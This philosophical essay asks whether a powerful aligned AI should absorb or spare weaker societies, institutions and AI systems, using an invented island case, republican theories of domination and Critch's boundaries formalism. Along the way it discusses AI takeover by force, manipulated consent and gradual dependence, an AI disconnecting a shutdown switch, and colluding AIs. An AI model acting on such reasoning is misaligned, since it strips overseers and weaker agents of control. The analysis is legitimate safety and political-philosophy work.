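# Should a powerful aligned AI preserve the autonomy of weaker agents it could absorb?

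## What the question asks

An aligned AI reliably acts on the values or instructions its makers meant it to have. Most writing on AI safety is about how to build such a system and what happens if the attempt fails. If the attempt succeeds, a powerful AI that does exactly what its makers intended may still meet a weaker agent, meaning a society, an institution or another AI system that has its own aims and could not resist it. The question is whether the powerful AI should take the weaker agent over, improve it, or merge it into itself.

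Incorporation, or absorption, means making a weaker agent part of a stronger one so that it no longer makes its own decisions. The weaker agent's people, buildings and computers may all survive.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats much of AI risk as a more intense version of a problem human politics already deals with, the balance of power between agents who want different things. This problem became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing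 human control over to AI*.

### An invented case

An imaginary island state has ten million people and a life expectancy of 60. An elected council governs it with the help of its own administrative AI. A minority of 200,000 people would leave if they could. Outsiders run a far stronger AI, which is aligned with them and not with the islanders. This AI could double the islanders' lifespans, and could also take over the island without a fight.

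Every choice involves a serious loss. In a steady population with a life expectancy of 60, about one person in sixty dies each year, or some 167,000 islanders. Sixty extra years for each of the ten million would add about 600 million years of life. But the islanders elected their council, and nobody in the story has accused it of anything. The case leaves open why the 200,000 cannot go. They might be too poor, the council might have closed the border, or no other country might take them, and the right response could depend on the reason.

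### Three readings of alignment

People use the word "aligned" for at least three different things, so we can't infer from the word alone what the outsiders' AI will do.

On the narrowest reading, an aligned AI obeys its principals, the people or bodies on whose behalf it acts. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines alignment roughly this way: a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. OpenAI's view is similar in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains how the company writes down the behaviour it wants from its models. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it wants its models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. The chain consists of OpenAI's own rules and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Users and developers cannot lift some hard limits, such as a bar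 on breaking the law. OpenAI gives respect for human autonomy as a reason for this approach. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for a great many people.

A purely obedient AI does whatever the outsiders order, whether that is to annex the island or to keep away from it. Under agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, the islanders are third parties, not the AI's principals. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) concludes that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal except where the action would break the law. That exception can protect the islanders only if some law that the AI must respect forbids the takeover.

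An AI's obedience can even make the islanders' position worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people could covertly seize control of humanity if they had a near-monopoly on aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outdoes humans at virtually all cognitive work. Such a plan needs an AI that follows orders. An AI that its operators could not steer would be dangerous for other reasons, but they could not deliberately use it against the islanders.

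Some writers want more from alignment than obedience. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, lists alignment to instructions, intentions, preferences and values, and only alignment to values requires the AI to tell right from wrong. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further. It argues that if moral truth is as objective as a theorem, and AIs are agents who can discover it, then an AI would depart from human values only where the designers' list of values gets morality wrong. In that case, the designers' instructions would no longer settle what happens to the island, and the islanders' wishes would count only to the extent that moral truth gives them weight.

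For an AI that promotes the good, 600 million years of life are at stake on the island. If negotiating with the council would delay the medicine by a year and annexation would not, the AI has a strong reason to annex. Carlsmith explains that this sort of reasoning tends to override boundaries because it relies on an axiology, a ranking of whole worlds by how good they are. An axiology covers what happens everywhere, including inside other agents' boundaries, so in Carlsmith's phrase it "is no respecter of boundaries". The Clippy of the essay's title is the AI in a well-known thought experiment that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power has the same problem in theory, because human bodies are an inefficient way of using atoms to produce pleasure. An axiology could avoid this problem by counting respect for boundaries as part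 of what makes a world good, which Carlsmith grants is possible but finds rare in practice. So whether a good-promoting AI spares the island depends on the details of its theory of the good.

The conflict can also arise from something much milder than turning people into raw material for pleasure. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold argue that, for safety's sake, people should want machines that behave better than humans do. But they warn that such machines would probably discourage lapses that humans take for granted, such as favouring one's own tribe, and could do so too smoothly for anyone to notice the restrictions. They ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

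An AI that respects rights would instead start from what Carlsmith calls niceness, which means giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own, even when those agents want things one finds pointless. Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding sect of humans who spend all their spare money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their yards. By ordinary liberal standards, their values are nobody else's concern. In a harder case, someone wakes up in a foreign civilisation that devotes all its resources to paperclips, with no suffering and very little happiness. Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that the visitor should mostly leave these people alone, even though the visitor has the power to reorganise them and likes fun much more than paperclips. Niceness still includes helping others on their own terms when doing so is easy. It also has limits, and Carlsmith accepts that serious abuses inside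 a country can justify crossing its border.

Applied to the island, this seems to mean that the AI should offer the medicine and accept a refusal, but it doesn't settle whose refusal counts. If the council turns the medicine down, islanders who wanted it will die sooner. If the council forbids the 200,000 to leave, its claim to run the island conflicts with their claim to run their own lives. An AI that respects rights still has to decide which of these claims takes priority.

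*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that we could avoid all this by aligning the AI with everybody, islanders included. The more people whose preferences an AI must satisfy, the less those preferences have in common, and soon they share almost nothing except words like justice, fairness and welfare, which are too coarse to steer an AI. The outsiders and the islanders can both sincerely favour welfare and still disagree about whether a long life under foreign management has more of it than a short one under the council. We therefore need to state in each case whose values the AI serves. The islanders are in a position that Price and Vold mention in passing, "at the mercy of some other tribe's AI".

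### Four options

The outsiders' AI can leave the island alone, protect it, help it or incorporate it.

Leaving the island alone means changing nothing about it or about the choices open to its people. Protecting it means stopping somebody else from conquering or wrecking it. The AI acts on the attacker and may never touch the island. Helping means giving the islanders something they can use or refuse, such as the medicine. Incorporating the island means the outsiders' AI makes the decisions in place of the council.

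An AI can combine these options. It could patrol the surrounding sea against invaders and never land, protecting the island while leaving it alone. It could give the council the recipe for the medicine and let the island's own hospitals make and administer it. Or it could annex the island and treat everyone, combining help with incorporation. It could divide the population, moving the 200,000 to a country it already runs and leaving the other 9.8 million as they are. It could also divide the work of government, running the hospitals and leaving the courts, schools and taxes to the council. But it can't both leave a body alone and incorporate it in the same matter at the same time.

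The options are more complicated than their names suggest. Protecting the island from a foreign threat is simple, but protecting the 200,000 from their own council would mean acting against the island's government, which the council would reasonably call an attack. If the AI left the island alone, 167,000 people would die every year while a treatment was available offshore. The AI could also change its mind the next week. Philosophers call this domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the stronger party ever uses it.

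### How incorporation can happen

Incorporation can come by force, by offer or by gradual dependence, and the same island could lose its council in any of these ways.

An AI uses force when its takeover goes ahead whatever the weaker agent answers, even if there is no fight. If an AI seized the island's power grid, payment system and communications overnight, it might not injure anyone, but the council's objections would still make no difference.

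An offer can be refused. The AI might propose that the council dissolve itself in exchange for doubled lifespans, and then accept a no. It matters who answers, because a yes from the majority would also bind the islanders who voted against it. The 200,000 who want to leave might be the keenest to accept, or might find that the border they hoped to cross had moved around them. It also matters how the AI obtained the yes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list, among other dangers, the use of AGI to manipulate populations into willingly accepting new leaders. To the population, that would feel like accepting an offer. But if the AI can produce whatever answer it likes, the answer no longer constrains it, and the case is much closer to force.

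Agents can gradually become dependent on an AI without anyone deciding to incorporate them. The AI might start by supplying the island's medicine. It then takes over scheduling for the clinics because it does this better, and a few years later the council adopts its budget forecasts because the island's own are worse. Each step helps the islanders, and they could have refused any of them. After thirty years the council still meets and votes, but nobody on the island can run the hospitals or check a forecast, and voting against the AI's advice means voting for people to die. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has a similar fear for the whole world, that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, even though no machine has formally replaced a government. It is hard to say when such a society lost its independence, and therefore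 when anyone should have objected.

### Societies, institutions and AI systems

The island contains all three kinds of weaker agent: a society (its people), institutions (its council, hospitals and courts), and a weaker AI system (its administrative AI). The outsiders' AI could treat each one differently, and incorporation affects each in a different way.

A society is made up of people with their own lives, and it can contain smaller groups that want different things, as the 200,000 do. When a stronger power absorbs a society, the people in that society suffer a loss that they can notice and mind.

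An institution consists of rules, offices and habits, so it can stop deciding anything while everyone in it keeps their job. Price and Vold describe an AI that allocates resources in a health system, perhaps more fairly and efficiently than people do, to the benefit of patients and taxpayers. Senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. This is the same kind of change that the island's council would undergo, on a smaller scale, though most people would not call it a conquest and many would call it an improvement.

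AI systems are the strangest of the three because their operators can copy, retrain or merge them, which nobody can do to a council or a people. People dispute whether an AI system can lose anything that matters to it. The island's administrative AI may be only a tool, though it may have aims in the thin sense that it steadily pursues the tasks the council gave it.

That system could also be perfectly aligned, with the council as its principal. The two AIs would then have conflicting aims even though neither had malfunctioned. The stronger one could quickly rewrite the weaker one without directly affecting any islander, and the council would keep giving instructions to a system that now worked for someone else.

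## Autonomy, sovereignty and domination

The islanders' autonomy can mean the freedom of each islander, the freedom of the island as a whole, or the standing of its government. The outsiders' AI could protect any one of these while destroying another, so someone has to define autonomy before the AI can respect it.

### Personal autonomy

Personal autonomy is a person's capacity and freedom to direct their own life by their own judgment. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. Raz held that autonomy requires the mental capacities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of significant options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation.

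In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall uses Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit to explain why options matter. Nobody pushed or tricked the man, and his mind works well, but he has nothing worth choosing between, so he can't lead his life on his own terms. Wall then describes a luckier person who gets whatever they would have chosen, because they would have chosen it, but has no control over whether they get it. Wall thinks this person still lacks control over their life, however well it suits them. If an AI predicted every islander's wishes and granted them before anyone asked, it would put the whole island in this position.

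Raz also held that autonomy has value only when people use it to pursue something good, so they generally lose nothing of value when bad options are taken away. On this view, the AI could quietly remove gambling and family feuds from the island and report no loss of valuable autonomy, which is close to the moral zoo that Price and Vold worry about. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that Raz's claim is too strong, and Wall argues that some people need access to bad options to have an adequate range at all. There is also the practical worry that the AI would decide which options were bad.

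### The island's independence

Self-determination is a group's control over its own institutions and future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, people who claim autonomy for their region deny that outsiders have any authority to make the rules they live by, however powerful those outsiders are. So the AI's ability to run the island well doesn't give it the right to do so. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, also distinguishes the ability to rule from the right to rule, while asking whether theories of government would survive a vast gap in ability between rulers and ruled. Rost draws on a long-standing argument for local government, that communities have reason to govern themselves even when a higher authority would be more efficient, because self-government is valuable in itself.

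Sovereignty is final authority within a domain, recognised by those outside it. The council has internal sovereignty if nobody on the island can overrule it, and external sovereignty if other powers treat it as the island's government and claim no authority over it.

The island could keep some of these things and lose others:

- The council closes the border and assigns everyone a job, with the support of most voters. The island keeps its sovereignty and its self-determination, but the 200,000 who want to leave lose much of their personal autonomy.
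- The AI abolishes the council, opens the border and offers everyone a choice of careers. Many islanders now have more personal autonomy than before, and the island has no self-determination.
- The AI runs every ministry but leaves the council its flag, embassies and treaties. The council still has external sovereignty and has lost the internal kind.
- Foreign governments stop recognising the council, which goes on governing undisturbed. It has kept internal sovereignty and lost the external kind.
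- A dictator replaces the council and wins recognition abroad. The island is as sovereign as ever, but its people no longer control its institutions.

An AI told to "respect the island's autonomy" would therefore need to know which kind of autonomy to put first. One possible answer starts from individuals. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit is willing to assume that power over a group matters because of how it affects the people in the group. If that is right, the council's independence is worth protecting because it protects islanders, and the council has a weaker claim to that independence when it uses it against the 200,000.

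### The benevolent master

Suppose the AI stays offshore and does nothing. The islanders keep their mental capacities and their options, and nobody coerces or manipulates them, so all of Raz's conditions seem to hold. If freedom is non-interference, meaning that nobody restricts your choices, the islanders are just as free as they were before the AI arrived.

Pettit thinks this leaves out domination. On his definition, someone interferes with your choice if they remove an option, attach a penalty to it, deceive you about it, or credibly threaten to do one of these things. Domination requires only the power to do such things more or less at will. If an employer could fire workers for their political opinions but lets them say what they like, the workers speak freely only because the employer permits it. Pettit traces the idea to ancient Rome, where a slave depended on the master's will no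 matter how much latitude the master gave.

Pettit is concerned with power over people's basic liberties, not with every trivial power that one person has over another. Basic liberties are the choices that matter for a good life in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. In his view, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

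An agent can also interfere with someone without dominating them. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) repeats Pettit's example of a drinker who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only on a day's notice. The friend's refusal to hand over the key that night restricts the drinker's choice, but on the drinker's own terms. Similarly, the AI could stop ships from entering the island's harbour without dominating anyone if the islanders had asked for the blockade and could end it.

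One reason a power that nobody uses can make people less free is that they adjust to it. *Digital Domination* (2025) points out that a slave will tailor his actions to what he expects the master to want, so the master controls him without doing anything. On the island, a councillor might drop a bill because of a rumour that the AI would dislike it, and the AI might never learn that the bill existed. Pettit goes further and claims that the islanders would be unfree even if they had no idea that the AI was there.

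The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is free in a choice only if nobody else has an unchecked power to interfere in it.
2. A master has an unchecked power to interfere in a slave's choices, and this is true even of a kind master who never does.
3. The master's kindness is not a check, because it depends on nothing except the master's own will.
4. So the slave of a kind master is not free.
5. The outsiders' AI could interfere in any islander's choices at any time, and nobody could stop it.
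6. The AI's good values are no more of a check than the master's kindness.
7. So the islanders are not free, even if the AI never interferes.

Premise 1 defines freedom, and people who think of freedom as non-interference will reject it. The main evidence for it is that most of us agree with step 4 as soon as we hear about the slave. Premise 5 is true because of how the case is set up.

An AI might differ from a human master on premise 6. As Simpson notes, Pettit does let an inner restraint count as a check if it disables the person, as a phobia does. A kind master's mood can change, but perhaps engineers could build an AI that was as unable to seize the island as a person with a terror of heights is to walk a tightrope. Someone might object that a system with such limits would not be a real agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most people can't form a genuine desire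 to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

However, whoever trained the AI could presumably retrain it. If the outsiders can edit its values, they have the unchecked power, and the AI's inability to want the island doesn't protect the islanders from them. This is even clearer with a purely obedient AI, which would take the island if the outsiders asked. So premise 6 could be false and the islanders would still have a human master.

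Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but denies that this has to be bad. If domination were always bad, Luck argues, we would have to hope that there is no God, and no advanced alien civilisation so benevolent that it would interfere with us only when this was right. Luck also imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. A friendly AI that couldn't act against human interests would let this happen, while one that could might prevent it. Luck prefers the second AI and concludes that we should want optimal freedom, which allows justified interference, rather than maximal freedom.

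This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that avoiding domination outweighs everything else, but it helps the islanders less. Luck's ideal dominator interferes only when it is right to do so, and the islanders can't tell whether the AI offshore is like that. Luck also isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be like that.

### Does everyone have a master?

Simpson argues that if Pettit is right about the kind master, then nobody has ever been free. Suppose a slave has three masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere alone, though any two could together. If one master is ready to interfere and the other two refuse to help, the slave does as he likes only because those two permit it. If all three are benevolent, the slave is safer, but he still depends on their goodwill and still has reason to flatter them.

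Simpson gives a realistic version set in rural India. A young Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the caste system, draws water from a well that the upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he can handle a lone attacker, but an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to join in an attack. The young man's safety depends on whether the bystanders join in. If every villager came to reject the caste system, he could draw his water without a thought of danger. The villagers would still be able to attack him together. Only their moral convictions would have changed, and Pettit's theory doesn't count convictions as a check on their power.

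Presidents and generals are in the same position, since enough people acting together could overpower any of them. A state can protect individuals from their neighbours, but then the people must be able to resist the state, and a people with that much power can also turn on any individual. Simpson concludes that we should stop requiring an external check on every power to interfere, and that to be free we have to rely partly on other people's virtue.

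Pettit replies that an agent who has power over you is different from a set of people who might one day come together and acquire it. Villagers who have no joint plan, and don't know that the others would back them, are only a possible threat. Citizens who keep a government in check are like drivers who follow the rules of the road, since the drivers share a plan for avoiding crashes but none for attacking cyclists. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, gives a related defence of republican theory, favouring a version on which the ability to interfere is domination only if it rests on a robust, structural inequality of power. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks that republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to say for certain.

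These replies may work for the young man at the well, but they don't work for the islanders. The AI is a single agent that knows its own strength and can make whatever plans it likes, and the inequality is extremely robust. Simpson discusses a test that the philosopher Niko Kolodny has suggested for being under someone's power, which is whether interference would happen if the stronger party decided to interfere and everyone else's will stayed the same. It would happen if the AI decided to interfere, but not if a single villager did.

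If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, then nobody such an AI could interfere with is free, however well it behaves. But if good values can remove domination, then the kind master's slave is free too, and the theory loses the example that made it convincing.

Pettit can soften the first half of the dilemma. He says a threat should concern you both because of how likely the interference is and because someone has the power to interfere at all. Good values make an AI less likely to interfere, but it still has the power to. So the islanders have excellent reason to prefer a considerate AI to a cruel one, even though both would be their masters. This seems right, but it means non-domination can't be the only thing that matters when we compare two very powerful AIs.

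Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that the more serious complaint against the kind master is about subordination, which means ranking below another person. On this view, inequalities of power are less objectionable when something tempers them, for instance if they are brief, narrow in scope or easy to escape. Nothing tempers the AI's power over the island, because it is permanent and covers everything, and the islanders can't escape it.

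But as Pettit explains, Kolodny holds that only natural persons can subordinate anyone, and that ranking an individual below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. An AI isn't a natural person either. For Kolodny, the complaint against the state is a complaint against the officials who make its decisions. The islanders could likewise complain about the outsiders whose orders the AI carries out. If the AI answered to nobody, there would apparently be no superior to complain about, which is hard to accept when the AI could end the island's independence tomorrow. Kolodny allows that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, though less so than inferiority.

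Pettit also objects that goodwill can cure subordination too easily on Kolodny's account. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If the trouble were only her inferior rank, a Torvald with entirely good will, perhaps one who even regretted his power, would solve it without any change in the law. The islanders have a similar reason to want more from the AI than goodwill. Kolodny's account is still useful for the islanders' relationship with the outsiders, who are people and could come to look down on them.

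### What would count as a check

Pettit holds that a check must come from outside the stronger party's will. It must remove the option of interfering, change the consequences of interfering, or keep the stronger party from considering it. The islanders might look for such a check in a binding commitment, the power to contest the AI's decisions, or rivalry between several AIs.

A promise never to touch the island is not enough, because the AI could break it. A commitment binds only if it would hold even after the AI changed its mind, or after the outsiders, who could retrain or replace the AI, changed theirs. They might scrap the ships and weapons that could reach the island, or put them under the council's control. On Pettit's account, the islanders wouldn't have to know about this to be free, because domination depends on the power that others actually have. But if they couldn't verify the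 commitment, they would keep guessing what the AI wanted and trying to please it. A commitment that nobody can undo also has a drawback, since it would still hold if the council began killing the 200,000. And an AI that gave up its ships could presumably build more, unless somebody was strong enough to stop it.

Contestation means that the weaker party can challenge a decision and get it reversed. According to Pettit, this requires a state to let people leave and to treat like cases alike under the law, with independent courts to make sure of it. Citizens must also be able to choose many of those who govern them and to challenge decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. If the system works, someone who loses can reasonably attribute the loss to bad luck. For example, if the AI builds a sea wall across a farmer's only good field, the farmer should have reason to believe that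 a fair procedure would have put the wall there even if the AI had borne him no ill will.

For this to work against the AI, the islanders must be able to tell when it has wronged them and to stop it using only the abilities they have. Rost insists that citizens can't contest arbitrary interference they can't recognise, and that people with the power to override an AI mustn't need skills beyond their own to use it. A shutdown switch that the council may legally press is not a check if the AI can disconnect it. Adding more procedures may not help much, because in Rost's analysis the various safeguards all rely on the same human capacity for oversight and start to fail together when the gap in ability is extreme.

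Commitments and appeals both seem to need something strong enough to enforce them, and the obvious candidate is another AI. Whether this helps depends on whether one AI could take the island alone and how likely the AIs are to turn together. Suppose, for illustration, that each AI has a 1% chance of turning against the island in the next decade. If there are three AIs, each able to take the island alone, and their chances are independent, the risk that at least one turns is about 3%. If at least two would have to turn to take the island, the risk falls to about 0.03%. But if all three are copies of one model, or take orders from the same outsiders, they will probably turn together, and the risk returns to roughly 1%.

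So dividing power protects the islanders only if the AIs can block one another and are unlikely to collude or to fail for the same reason. The islanders would be in the position of Simpson's slave with three masters, and Pettit's reply to Simpson is weaker here than it was for the villagers, because villagers and drivers have no easy way to form a plan against one person, while several AIs in constant contact might agree on one in seconds. It would help if one of the stronger AIs had the council as its principal, since the islanders would then have some say in the balance of power they live under.

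### What is left to preserve

If the AI is stronger than anything that could restrain it, the islanders can't have freedom in Pettit's full sense. Rost reaches a similar conclusion about government by a superintelligence, and thinks that better institutions won't solve the problem of domination under a permanent gap in ability, so it calls for new theory.

Much of what we ordinarily mean by autonomy doesn't depend on equal power, though. The AI can leave the islanders' minds alone and not coerce or manipulate them. It can also avoid reducing their options, or arranging those options so that only one ever looks attractive. The island keeps its self-determination as long as the council makes the important decisions, including some the AI considers mistakes, and the islanders still understand their own affairs well enough to decide. Sovereignty depends partly on recognition, which the AI and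 its principals can give by treating the council's refusals as final.

The islanders would still lack a guarantee, though they could have a partial one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that domination comes in degrees. It depends on which choices the stronger party can interfere with, how easily it can do so and how much those choices matter. An AI that could sink the island's fishing fleet but had no access to its ballots or private messages would have less power over its politics than one that also had access to them. The outsiders could give up the most dangerous powers first, starting with those that bear on basic liberties. The islanders would have to rely on the good character of the AI, and of the people who can change it, for protection from whatever power remained, much as Simpson thinks everyone already relies on their neighbours. But the islanders would be in danger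 if a single agent turned on them, whereas the young man at the well is in danger only if several villagers turn on him at once.

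## What counts as a separate agent, and the case of weaker AI systems

An AI can absorb only something that was separate from it. The island's council seems separate enough, because it has its own members, building and votes. It is less clear whether the council's administrative AI is separate, because it might run in the same rented data centre as the outsiders' AI, and might even be a copy of the same model. So we need to know what would make the administrative AI a distinct agent before asking whether the stronger AI should leave it alone.

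### Inside, outside and the boundary

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, offers a definition meant to cover anything from a cell to a country. It divides the world into four parts:

- The interior, which Critch calls the viscera, is the agent's inner workings. For the council, this includes what its members believe and how they reach decisions.
- The active boundary is the part that the interior mainly controls, in other words the agent's actions. The council's laws and orders belong here.
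- The passive boundary is the part that the environment mainly controls, in other words the agent's perceptions. The council's petitions, reports and news belong here.
- The environment is everything else.

The interior and the environment influence each other entirely, or almost entirely, through actions and perceptions. Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two others in this way a Markov blanket. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about one side gives you no further information about the other. Critch's version is "directed" because influence goes out through actions and comes in through perceptions.

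A separate agent's boundary and interior must also make decisions together that keep the whole arrangement going. A sealed jar has an inside and an outside, but it does nothing to stay sealed. The council keeps itself going by holding elections, swearing in new members and guarding its treasury, and absorbing it ends this decision-making.

### Measuring a breach

No real boundary is perfect, so Critch measures how much gets through it. Infiltration is influence that reaches an agent's interior or its actions without first passing through its perceptions:

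Infiltration = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Here V is the interior, A the active boundary, P the passive boundary, E the environment and t the time step. I(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits you learn about Y from X when you already know Z. Agg combines the values from all time steps into one figure, such as their average or maximum. Infiltration is high when an agent's next state contains information about the environment that its current state and perceptions did not. Critch defines exfiltration in the same way for information that leaves the interior without passing through the agent's actions, as would happen if someone could read a councillor's mind.

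Suppose the environment contains a fair coin and the agent's interior holds a single bit, which starts at 0. A technician tosses the coin and writes the result directly into the interior. Someone who knew everything about the agent beforehand would still have one bit of uncertainty about the result. Learning the interior's new state removes all of that uncertainty, so infiltration on this step is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

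Now suppose the technician shows the agent the coin, and the agent's own rule is to copy down what it sees. On the first step only the perception changes, so the interior contains no information about the coin. On the next step the interior changes to match, but anyone who knows the perception already knows how the coin fell, so infiltration is 0 bits. The agent ends up holding the same bit as in the previous case, but this time it got the bit through perception.

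Persuasion takes the second route, so it also scores zero, whether the message is an honest warning, a lie, or something the AI has designed around a councillor's known weaknesses. The outsiders' AI could persuade every councillor to dissolve the council and still score zero on infiltration.

Critch wants boundaries to rule out more than this. A later post in the same series, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, says that when people are deciding whether to correct an AI, the AI must not mess with their perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that diminishes their autonomy to decide. That would cover manipulation, but applying it requires a way to tell a message that diminishes someone's autonomy from one that informs them, and the formula doesn't provide one.

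The formula also gives zero when control is fully predictable or power goes unused. If the technician's coin has heads on both sides, the outcome is certain, so infiltration is zero even though the technician sets the interior every time. An AI that could rewrite the council's records but never does gets the same score as an AI that can't, and the kind master whom Pettit objects to would score zero too. Averaging understates brief breaches, since a one-bit breach on one step in a thousand averages 0.001 bits. Using the largest value at any step instead gives the full bit.

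So it would be a mistake to give an AI this formula as its whole definition of respect. The formula is useful because it separates force from offers without requiring anyone to know what the weaker agent wants. Critch thinks this is a major advantage, since agents with very different preferences could still agree about facts of information and causation.

### What boundaries could be used for

David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by "davidad", hopes to base safety rules for very powerful AI on this idea. A comment in the compilation gives Dalrymple's favourite goal as "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which Dalrymple considers much less ambitious than teaching an AI all of human values. The proposal would not require the AI to care about anyone. People would confine the superintelligent system, take from it only plans for limited tasks, and check each plan against formal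 conditions, one of which forbids violating the natural boundaries of humans.

In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple says the aim is to have formal rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy or, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. Dalrymple agrees that such rules wouldn't be enough for safety, and that clean air and water would probably need separate conditions.

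One summary of Dalrymple's plan in the compilation suggests that an AI that only guarded boundaries could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary. This is awkward for the island, since the islanders' extra 60 years would also come from changes inside their bodies. Dalrymple gives the example of a patient who agrees to surgery, which an overzealous guardian of boundaries would prevent. The plan still needs a theory of how agents open their boundaries to each other. Critch gives an example from paramecia, which are single-celled organisms. If one opens up to exchange DNA and leaves the other free to decide whether to do the same, the exchange crosses a boundary without violating it. Dalrymple would like a general set of "boundary protocols" for such cases but doesn't yet see how to fill in the mathematics. Consent to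 a full merger would presumably need more than a protocol for exchanging DNA.

A reader of the compilation raises a more serious objection. Suppose an AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, and then stops. Everyone dies, though the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. The author replies that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. This seems right, but a rule about boundaries alone would still allow an AI that never promised anything to make people gradually dependent on it and then stop.

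An AI that defends boundaries must also choose which ones to defend. According to a comment on the dialogue, property and self-governing communities may have several possible boundaries, and people settle on one through law and custom. One could draw a boundary around the island, the 200,000 who want to leave, or each islander. Each might qualify under Critch's definition, but an AI that defended the island's boundary against everyone would be helping to keep the minority from leaving.

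Dalrymple's interviewer suggests that other agents are sovereign from your point of view only to the extent that you don't know what is going on inside them. The interviewer thinks the idea of a boundary no longer holds if you have a detailed enough brain scan and can run it. This seems too strong, because a machine's ability to predict my decisions would not make me less able to make them.

 

But a strong AI that could simulate the council might start to treat it as part of its environment. Dalrymple suggests that the AI use boundaries to identify the humans, then treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if it could predict them as easily as scripted characters.

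### Agents that people can copy, merge and edit

Nobody can yet make a full scan of a councillor, but the operators of an AI system already have a complete copy of it. Its interior is its weights (the numbers set during training) and its working memory. It perceives through the text and data it receives, and acts through its replies and commands. Infiltration would be zero if the outsiders' AI sent the island's administrative AI a message, and high if it overwrote the weights. But infiltration would also be high whenever the council retrained its own system, which is ordinary maintenance. To object to the overwriting but not the retraining, we need to know who is entitled to change the weights.

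Copying makes agents hard to count. Suppose the council runs a thousand copies of its system, one in each clinic and office. Each copy receives different information and soon knows different things, so by Critch's definition there could be a thousand agents. Critch also discusses functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every system that runs the same function. Such an agent treats all its copies as itself, so there would be one agent in a thousand places, and deleting a copy would be a minor loss. Critch points out that someone still has to decide when two nearly identical programs are running the same function.

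Merging raises a similar problem. Engineers can average the weights of two related models, or train a third model to imitate both. Neither original system goes on making decisions, but something of each survives in the result. If the outsiders' AI overwrote the island's system but kept the old weights on a disk, the weaker agent would have stopped without being destroyed, and someone could restart it the next day, which is impossible with a conquered people.

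Whom their administrative AI serves probably matters most to the islanders. They would lose little if someone replaced it with a different model that was just as loyal to the council, but a great deal if someone kept the same weights and changed whose instructions came first.

### Does a weaker AI matter for its own sake?

The islanders' interests would give the outsiders' AI a reason to spare the council's system even if that system were only a tool. If AI systems can have interests of their own, the system's own interests might be a further reason to spare it.

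In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that some digital minds could have stronger claims than any human, because they might get far more wellbeing out of the same resources or have a higher moral status. People could also copy such minds very quickly, so their numbers could grow as fast as the supply of hardware. Shulman and Bostrom don't conclude that digital minds should replace humans. In one of their examples, digital minds receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. A utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything, and humans might find it nearly as good as keeping everything, because an economy of digital minds would be so much richer.

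This is a reason to look for compromises, but only if wealth increases enormously. Copying also makes it hard to give AIs the same rights as people. If an island of ten million people gave one AI citizenship and a vote, its copies could outvote them a week later.

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to niceness rather than adding up wellbeing. Most of us would let the sect of human paperclip collectors keep its yards, so we can't deny an AI everything merely because it wants something we find pointless. Carlsmith argues that AIs with values different from ours may deserve some stake in society, and that we shouldn't assume we must either make their values match ours or defeat them. Giving them a stake doesn't require giving them power over anyone else.

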